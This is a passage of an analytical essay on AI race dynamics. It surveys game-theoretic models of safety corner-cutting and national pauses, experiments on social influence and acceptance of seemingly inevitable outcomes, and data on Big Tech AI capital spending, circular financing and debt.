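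In its Annual Economic Report, the BIS (2026) uses the model to compare a future in which AI earns the full projected revenue with one in which AI's productivity is 50% lower and firms lose part of their financing. As the sector invests more, its revenue after investment costs and debt payments shrinks, and could become negative in the second case. According to the report, the race "may be partly driven by the perception" that few companies will dominate. Firms that believe this will compete as if it were true, even if it is not.

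*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), by contrast, finds that AI developers invest too little. It uses data on their market shares to calculate how fast a model loses customers when it isn't improved and its rivals keep up with the frontier. The estimated rate is 2.78 log points a year, which would leave the model with about 6% of its original share after twelve months. Even so, the paper estimates that a small improvement in capability is worth 17% more to society than to the firm that makes it. This comparison holds rivals' strategies fixed, however, so it leaves out how one firm's spending leads others to spend more.

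Both results could be partly right. Companies may spend too much on outdoing each other and too little on improvements that mostly benefit their customers. Economists are much more certain that rivalry distorts investment than they are about the size of the distortion, or even its direction.

### Cutting corners on safety

Companies can also race by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formalise this problem for AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

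A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than corner-cutting.

In a race with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points, a gain of about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, an expected loss of 0.05. The team therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety. With five teams, the gain is the same, but each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.02. All five then lower their safety to 0.4.

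The surprising result is about information. The table shows the probability of disaster that follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it loses less by taking risks. If capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when cutting corners would help them. The order of the last two columns can reverse, since public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

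In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could argue that real teams knew almost nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Frontier labs now publish test scores and use each other's products, so they are much closer to the model's most dangerous case, in which every team knows how capable the others are.

Other kinds of information can make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends profits for both. For example, a firm would continue if another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 2% but carried a 1% risk of losing everything. As the technology advances, the gain falls relative to the risk, and eventually stopping becomes worthwhile as long as the rival stops too.

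If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop at the same point. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and, with no one left to race, will also want to stop. In several versions of the model, two such firms go only slightly further than a monopolist would. But if news of a stop arrives late, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster strikes. So it may be dangerous for rivals to know each other's strength, but helpful for them to know whether the other has stopped.

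*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for firms to hurry: the race itself, their impatience for profits, and their disregard for the harm that a disaster would do to others. Ending the race would not remove every reason to hurry, since an impatient monopolist might still go too fast.

### One pair of governments, two different games

The usual argument against a national pause is that if one country doesn't build the most powerful AI, another will. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description and invites readers to enter their own estimate of the chance of disaster. That estimate can change which type of game the race is.

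Suppose two equally capable governments each choose whether to race or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one races, it wins and gains some amount, and the other loses the same amount. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any race carries a risk of disaster, in which each government loses 100. The table shows one government's average payoff, again with invented numbers.

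| Chance of disaster | Value of winning | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 0 | 8 | −28 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 20 | 0 | −16 | −44 | −30 | Coordination game |
| 30% | 60 | 0 | 12 | −72 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the top row, a government that races alone has a 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100. Its average payoff is 8, which is better than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause. If the other government races, racing is again better, because it yields −10 and pausing yields −28. Both governments therefore race, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

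When the chance of disaster is 30%, racing against a government that has paused has a payoff of −16, so a government that expects the other to pause will pause too. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race. This is a *coordination game*, in which each side does best by doing what the other does, and both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable. In the bottom row, the chance of disaster is the same, but winning is worth three times as much, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

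With a prize of 20, the switch comes when the chance of disaster reaches about 17%, and with a prize of 60, at 37.5%. A change in either government's estimate of that chance is enough to move them from one game to the other, even if the technology and the rivalry stay the same. But one optimistic government is enough to start a race. If the prize is 20 and one government puts the risk at 10%, it will race regardless, and a government that puts the risk at 30% will then race too.

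### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works this out in more detail for artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. The teams in Armstrong's model never regarded a disaster as worse than a hated rival's success, and they could not pause. Roussel and colleagues drop both restrictions. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and let the harm from losing control, *C*, be any multiple of that benefit. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers.

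Two other numbers matter. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. σ is technological uncertainty, which in the formulas determines how far luck decides the winner. For two evenly matched countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a country that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give these results:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What each country does |
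|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Does whatever it expects the other to do |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever the other does |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty helps even more, because a country gains less by rushing when luck matters more. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

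An uneven race can end with only one country pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides paused, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely, while the laggard races because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. The leader still wins 62% of the time.

In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, completely safe development than to a ban. Nobody would get the prize during a real moratorium, which could make one less attractive than the model implies.

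Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control is increasingly seen as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023. This is good evidence that scientists and voters are worried, but much weaker evidence about the values governments act on. Many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. If governments agreed, and also accepted the 15% estimate of the risk, the model implies that each would already have paused alone. They have not, so they probably think disaster is less likely, or do not weigh these risks as the model assumes.

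Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less optimistic about restraint. In their RAND study, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk, countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived costs are higher, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, so it can show how countries might slow down but not whether AGI is inevitable.

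### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of an American project to build superintelligence argue that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that it is a reason not to race. China, they argue, would have good reason to sabotage or attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also be the most dangerous AI to lose control of, and the sudden leap in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the AI were kept under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower American democracy.

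They conclude that governments face what they call a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of catastrophe. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as catastrophe. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If it came to believe that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%, it would stop for the same reason.

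Inspections could change that estimate, but they may also reveal military secrets, and governments often prefer an arms race to being spied on. Katzke and Futerman concede that this problem probably rules out arms control for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work and the economy would not yet depend on it.

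This is the weakest part of their case. The companies most likely to reach superintelligence also sell general-purpose AI, and they use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both purposes. An inspector might be able to count the chips in a building but would find it much harder to tell whether the next model would be an ordinary product or something far more powerful.

### When belief keeps the race going

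In a prisoner's dilemma between two governments, each races even if it is certain that the other will pause. Persuading them that the race is avoidable would therefore not stop the race. Stopping it would require changing the payoffs, for example by punishing the country that races or sharing the winner's gains.

In a coordination game, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the middle row of the governments' payoff table, where the chance of disaster is 30% and the prize is 20, a government does better by racing if it thinks the other is more than about 53% likely to race. With the same danger and prize, both governments race if they both put that likelihood at 60%, confirming each other's fears, and both pause if they both put it at 50%.

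The claim that nobody can stop the race implies that the probability of the other side racing is close to 100%. A government that accepts this will race, which gives the other government a reason to do the same. The belief in inevitability is then self-fulfilling in the strict sense, unlike the optimism in Caballero's July model. An observer who later saw both governments racing could easily conclude that they had no choice.

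Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms. They study a case in which each firm would prefer to stop immediately if its rival did, but fears that the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can undermine the agreement to stop at once when trust is intermediate, because each firm may wait until it sees that the other has stopped. The agreement becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough.

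The heads of two frontier labs have described preferences of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that planned to race anyway might make them too. If the statements are sincere, though, a public call to slow down, like the one company leaders made in September 2026, could affect development by changing what rivals expect of each other.

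Governments may also be wrong about whether they have a rival in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives talk as if it were. They warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. In a coordination game, the belief that the United States was not going to stop would be enough to make Chinese officials race, even if they did not share the American view of AI.

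## Experiments on early success, resignation and talk of a race

A belief can keep a race going only if people act on what they hear about others. Psychologists and sociologists have run controlled experiments on whether people do this, though mostly with songs, petitions and speed limits rather than AI.

### Eight versions of one music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They recruited 14,341 people, mainly through a site for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's appeal. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had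 downloaded each song. The counts in every world began at zero.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular songs less popular, than they were among visitors who saw no download counts. The hits also differed between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, visitors saw the songs in a single list with the most downloaded at the top. This stronger signal increased the inequality between songs and the differences between worlds.

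Someone who saw only one of the experiment's eight worlds would have seen clear hits and might have thought their success was inevitable. Salganik and colleagues point out that social influence makes success look predictable in retrospect while making it harder to predict in advance. AI's development may likewise look inevitable because nobody can compare it with other histories.

Salganik and Watts then tested false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. Once participants had produced a genuine ranking of songs, the researchers inverted it, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs regained their popularity, so the market as a whole did not stay inverted.

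Visitors to the inverted markets also downloaded fewer songs overall, so false popularity changed which songs did well without making the market bigger. The AI loop, by contrast, is supposed to increase total investment. The music experiments, like Arthur's model, are therefore better evidence about which company or method wins than about how fast the industry grows.

### Small gifts on real websites

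In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested whether success breeds success on four existing websites. They gave randomly chosen recipients a small advantage and compared them with others who got nothing. The table gives results from three of the sites. The Kickstarter figures come from *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014), and the other two rows come from SUNY, van de Rijt's university at the time.

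| Website | Gift | Later success with the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | A small donation | 70% attracted more funding | 39% |
| Wikipedia (online encyclopedia) | An award for productive editors | 40% received another award | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 66% gained another signature | 52% |

On the fourth site, Epinions, the team rated some new product reviews "very helpful". Two weeks later those reviews still had more positive ratings than the others.

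When the team repeated the Kickstarter experiment, the first donation helped much more than the next three combined. Of the projects that received no gift, 32% attracted further funding, compared with 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four. Soong Moon Kang, a member of the team, says in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that such help has much more effect on those who start with very little. The finding applies better to a start-up looking for its first investor than to a frontier lab that already has billions of dollars.

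The petition result was also weaker than it looks, because the difference in average further signatures (2.32 for petitions with the gift and 1.74 for the others) was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore ran a larger test with 400 very similar petitions about economic inequality, giving each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. Not counting people who signed more than one of the petitions, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 for petitions that began with 5 to 0.81 for those that began with 59.

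This effect was statistically significant but tiny. It took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more, a loop gain of less than 0.01. The effect was no longer significant when the analysis included repeat signers, one of whom had signed 321 of the 400 petitions.

van de Rijt and colleagues had deliberately isolated a single mechanism, the effect of seeing that strangers have signed. On the real site, popular petitions also appear on the homepage, and supporters forward them to friends. These mechanisms could add up to a much higher gain. Much the same is true of AI, where a successful company gets money and computing power as well as a reputation.

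### When a false lead lasts

In some experiments, a less appealing option that gets ahead stays ahead, while in others people soon return to the more appealing one. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to what happens when an option moves from just behind to just ahead.

Suppose that people choose between A and B, and that when the two are equally popular, 45% choose A and 55% choose B, giving B an advantage in appeal of 10 percentage points. Some people also side with the majority, however small it is, so 35% choose A when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. If A happens to get ahead, more than half of the newcomers choose it, and it can keep its lead because the jump of 20 points outweighs B's advantage of 10. If the jump were only 6 points, from 42% to 48%, a narrow lead for A would soon disappear.

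The less appealing option can win in the long run whenever the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. In the first example, the paper's formula gives A at least a 13% chance of keeping its majority for good. Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the rule against three earlier experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run on 28 of the 29 questions where the jump was larger than the difference in appeal, but on only 5 of the 26 where it was not.

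One of these experiments asked people about matters of taste, such as which of two artworks they preferred. The researchers gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, but it still ended up behind on all seven questions. In another experiment, Americans saw only whether Democrats or Republicans had so far supported a statement more. On 19 of 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up agreeing more than the other party in at least one of eight separate groups.

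Some of the runs had only 100 participants, and a longer run might have corrected a few of the results. The paper calls these outcomes lock-in, although participants could have switched without losing anything, unlike typists who had learned QWERTY. Even so, the rule suggests that imitation alone can keep people choosing a worse option only if they see the alternatives as fairly similar. A narrow lead on a widely watched AI test might attract far more customers than the difference in quality justifies, but a clearly better rival should be able to overcome that advantage.

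False bad news may also fade faster than false good news. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site. A false vote in favour of a comment led to more favourable votes, while a false vote against one attracted further negative votes but also enough positive ones to cancel them. Hype about AI may not always outlast gloom, though, because investors stand to lose money and voters on a website do not. Gloom can last for years, as it did in the AI winter of the 1980s.

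### Forecasts and rising prices

Two experiments come closer to testing the loop's first link, from expectations to money. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a computer game for real money. They pumped up a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the round's earnings if it burst. Players occasionally saw forecasts that the odds might improve or worsen. The odds never systematically changed, but the forecasts affected how much risk players took and how much they earned.

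The forecasts changed how people played, but no amount of pumping could improve the odds in later rounds. The game therefore left out the part of a self-fulfilling expectation in which acting on a forecast helps it come true, as might happen when an investor funds a data centre and improves AI's prospects.

*So, It's Pricier Than Before, but Why?* reports two experiments on the reasons given for a price increase. Participants who read that an asset's price was rising because others were buying it took more risks than those who read a different reason or none. This supports the idea that investors copy one another, but the experiments didn't measure how large the effect is among professionals who manage billions of dollars and have analysts to check the reasons they hear.

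### Accepting what seems certain

If people come to like whatever they expect to happen, telling them that AI's path is inevitable could weaken opposition to it. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested for this tendency in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. The researchers gave 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University a forecast each, supposedly by experts who had predicted the last four elections almost perfectly. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43% win for Al Gore to a 51–43% win for George W. Bush.

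Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate more desirable when they read that he would probably win, even if he belonged to the other party. The effect was weakest when Democrats rated Bush. People who supported neither party showed no such effect, presumably because they cared less about the result.

An election forecast also reveals what other voters think, so people might simply have been adopting the majority's view. In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues therefore had 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students objected less to a large increase when they thought it more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when they thought it less likely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. Students still preferred cuts to increases, however likely the increases were.

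Later experiments found that certainty matters more than high probability. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group learned nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

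Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was only likely liked it less. The two effects were about equal in size and came from frequent drivers. Students who seldom drove hardly reacted.

The team then asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said using a phone in the car mattered less to them. Those who read that officials still had to approve it said it mattered more, even when the chance of a vote against the ban was "quite small". Neither effect appeared among Americans who read about the same ban in India.

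If this pattern holds for AI, calling superintelligence certain would affect people very differently from calling it 90% likely. People who thought it was certain would tend to accept it, while those who thought it could still be stopped might resist more strongly than if they had heard no forecast. Barnett and colleagues present AI's future as certain, saying it is already written. Most forecasters give probabilities, and experts disagree in public, so few people are likely to be as sure about AI as the students were about their speed limit.

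These findings are tentative. The speed-limit experiment had only about 25 students in each group, and its overall effects were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated. A follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that people also reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. Certainty is therefore only one of several things that affect whether people accept a restriction.

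Laurin later studied real bans. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 people in San Francisco the day before a ban on plastic water bottles began and 50 in the following week, and found more support for the ban in the later group. In Ontario, she questioned smokers about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, then questioned 127 of them again two days before it took effect and 121 two days after. The later group remembered having smoked less in the forbidden places than they had first reported.

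The third and largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

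Laurin could not randomly assign people to live under a ban or a president, so other events in the same days might explain part of the change, though the short time between her surveys makes this less likely. All of her respondents already expected the change, yet their attitudes still shifted when it became real. Expecting AI to transform society may therefore produce much less acceptance than living with the result. Acceptance also depends on the issue. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them, whereas the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage moved opinion less.

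The theory behind this research draws on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. In a classic experiment, people argue for something they disagree with, and dissonance theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they chose to argue for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that when many laboratories repeated this experiment, attitudes changed whether or not people had a choice. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, caution that they tested one type of experiment and did not set out to disprove the theory. The laboratories did not repeat Kay's or Laurin's experiments, in which nobody chose the tuition fees or the speed limit.

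All these studies measured attitudes, mostly towards things the participants could do little about. For resignation to strengthen the AI loop, it would also have to change what people do, for example by leading a minister to drop a bill or an engineer to take a job at a frontier lab. People can work on a technology they resent, or vote to regulate one they accept.

### Describing AI as a race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested whether arguments about a race between the United States and China would change which policies Americans supported. They surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018. One group read an argument for staying ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest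 more in military AI, and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

The arguments mostly had little effect, except that the warning about an arms race reduced support for more military investment. The nationalist argument did not noticeably increase that support. Many people saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, and agreed with both.

This result can be relevant to the claim that talk of a race causes one, but it doesn't test it directly. Everyone in the survey, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment compared arguments about what to do in a race, and had no group that thought there was no race. A more direct test would give some people the same facts about Chinese AI without the word "race" or any suggestion of a contest. The survey was also done when hardly anyone had used a chatbot,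 and its respondents were members of the public, who do not set military budgets.

### Playing out the race

In role-play exercises called Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing which technologies to develop and negotiating with one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between players often made the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

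A game like this can reveal options that planners have overlooked, such as stealing a rival's model instead of building one, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely a race is. The designers decide which technologies exist and what a player gains by reaching them first, so a game that rewards speed will tend to produce races. Players lose nothing real if the simulated world ends in disaster, so they may take risks that a president would not. Many players are also interested in AI risk before they take part.

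The 43 games had no control group, so they were not an experiment either. The organisers could turn them into one by randomly giving half the groups a reliable way to check whether a rival had paused. If those groups paused more often, that would support Fudenberg and Koh's argument that seeing a rival stop makes it easier to stop. The rules would still be invented, but the comparison would show how players responded when one of them changed.

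### The loop as a whole

No experiment has followed a change all the way round the loop. The song and donation experiments come closest, because each download or gift could influence the next person. But they involve only one kind of actor and last a few months at most. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the links through researchers and regulators. Even measuring one link precisely would leave the loop's gain unknown.

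Duncan Watts, who helped design the music market, told Yong that researchers cannot ethically or practically hand out early career advantages at random, or publish random bad news about the housing market. He called the websites in van de Rijt's experiments "rather simple and special" compared with the systems people really care about.

An experiment on the AI industry would face the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers would need several separate industries, each with its own investors, engineers and government, and would have to raise expectations in some and wait years for the results. But the same investors fund rival labs, engineers move between them, and governments watch one another, so a change in one place would soon affect the others.

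## What spending and market data show about investors

AI companies and their suppliers publish what they spend, borrow and earn. These accounts show how much money is involved and give some idea of whether investors' expectations merely follow AI's progress or also drive it. They can't replace an experiment, because expectations and the technology changed at the same time.

### Capital expenditure since 2022

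Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five firms' capital expenditure from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure ($ billions) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
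| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The shares of GDP are approximate, because the companies also build abroad and some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Spending was flat in 2023 and rose sharply only in 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the first push to spend more probably came from a product that people could see working.

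Spending has continued to rise. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four largest spenders (all but Oracle) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that to $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

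### Inferring beliefs from spending

If companies invest only when they expect to profit, their spending indicates how productive they think AI is. Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*. Wachter and Wachter use it to estimate how large an improvement in AI would justify the spending.

They assume that equipment lasts four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the five companies owned four times that much, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion if the forecasts are right. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, they want twice as much equipment. If productivity rises by a factor of *m*, their total spending in billions of dollars is

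2,452 = 155 + 620 × (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *m*

The first term covers replacing the equipment that wears out in the first year, the second covers buying the additional equipment, and the third covers replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7, so the companies are spending as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive.

The result depends on the assumptions. Wachter and Wachter calculated the last row of this table, and the three rows above it were calculated by putting other numbers into their formula.

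| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.7 |
| Spending in 2027 only matches the 2026 forecast | 2.4 |
| Equipment lasts six years, as Alphabet expects of its servers | 2.3 |
| Rivalry makes companies spend 1.5 times what they otherwise would, as in the BIS model's baseline | 1.9 |
| Companies buy most of the new equipment late in the period | 3.4–5.0 |

The factor also differs between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They are investing in much the same technology, so the factor must reflect something besides beliefs about AI, such as Oracle's hope of catching up with larger rivals.

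The forecasts of economic growth vary much more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single 2.7-fold gain would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. They suppose there is a 50% chance of another gain of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. One more gain would raise the total to about 20 points, and two more to 58. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so most of this range comes from an assumption rather than the spending data.

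Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they have estimated what managers believe, and that managers could be wrong. Their method also can't show where the beliefs came from, because spending would look the same whether managers were impressed by AI's results or by other investors' enthusiasm.

### Amazon's investment in Anthropic

In the simplest kind of circular financing, a cloud company might invest $1 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $1 billion in revenue and owns part of the lab, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

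Amazon's dealings with Anthropic partly follow this pattern. Amazon invested around $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments from 2023, according to Fortune (2026). The capefearadvisors blog post *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, based on Amazon's accounts, that Amazon may invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic money, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power.

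Anthropic, in turn, has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud business, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Amazon can record this as revenue only as it supplies the computing power, but the commitment already affects investment. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on the capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to use.

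Amazon's $8 billion would cover at most 8% of the promised payments, or 13% if it invested the extra $5 billion. The rest would have to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or loans. The payments would average about $10 billion a year, while Amazon's cloud business spent $51 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This deal is too small to explain most of Amazon's spending.

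The increase in Anthropic's valuation may matter more than the cash. Amazon reported in April 2026 that its stake was worth about $74 billion, more than nine times what it had paid. A lab with a higher valuation can raise more money by selling the same share of itself, then spend that money on more computing power. If that leads to better products and more customers, the higher valuation has helped to justify itself.

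Outsiders can't easily add up all such deals. In its annual report, the BIS says their terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and warns that companies may pledge the same asset to several lenders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

### From cash to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for new equipment out of their profits and had much less debt than other American companies. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, explains that AI investment has become too large to fund from profits alone. Companies now also issue bonds, lease data centres and borrow from *private credit* funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through a bank.

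By October the pressure on cash was much greater. *Free cash flow* is the money left from a company's operations after capital expenditure. Fitzgerald puts the combined total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

Private credit funds have lent over $200 billion to companies in AI and related fields, up from almost nothing about a decade ago. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the average loan to these companies is nearly twice as large as the average loan to other borrowers. But the interest rates are almost the same, at 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark for these companies and 6.1 for others. Lenders apparently consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders pay prices that imply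 exceptional profits. The researchers conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much profit.

The gap between the two markets has a less worrying explanation. Shareholders benefit if a company makes a fortune, but a lender still gets back only the loan and the interest, so it has no reason to charge less just because that might happen. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than the bulletin suggests.

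Debt makes the loop more sensitive to changes in sentiment. A company that invests its own profits can ignore pessimistic investors for a while, but one that borrows has to keep persuading lenders. According to Lichtenberg, the BIS warned in June that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". Companies with enough cash might then keep building, while those that rely on loans would have to stop.

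Reported debt also leaves out many obligations. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* cites an estimate by *Nikkei* that five large technology companies have $1.65 trillion in liabilities that don't appear on their balance sheets, compared with about $1.35 trillion in reported debt. Most of the recent increase came from long-term commitments to AI infrastructure.

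### Commitments that outlast optimism

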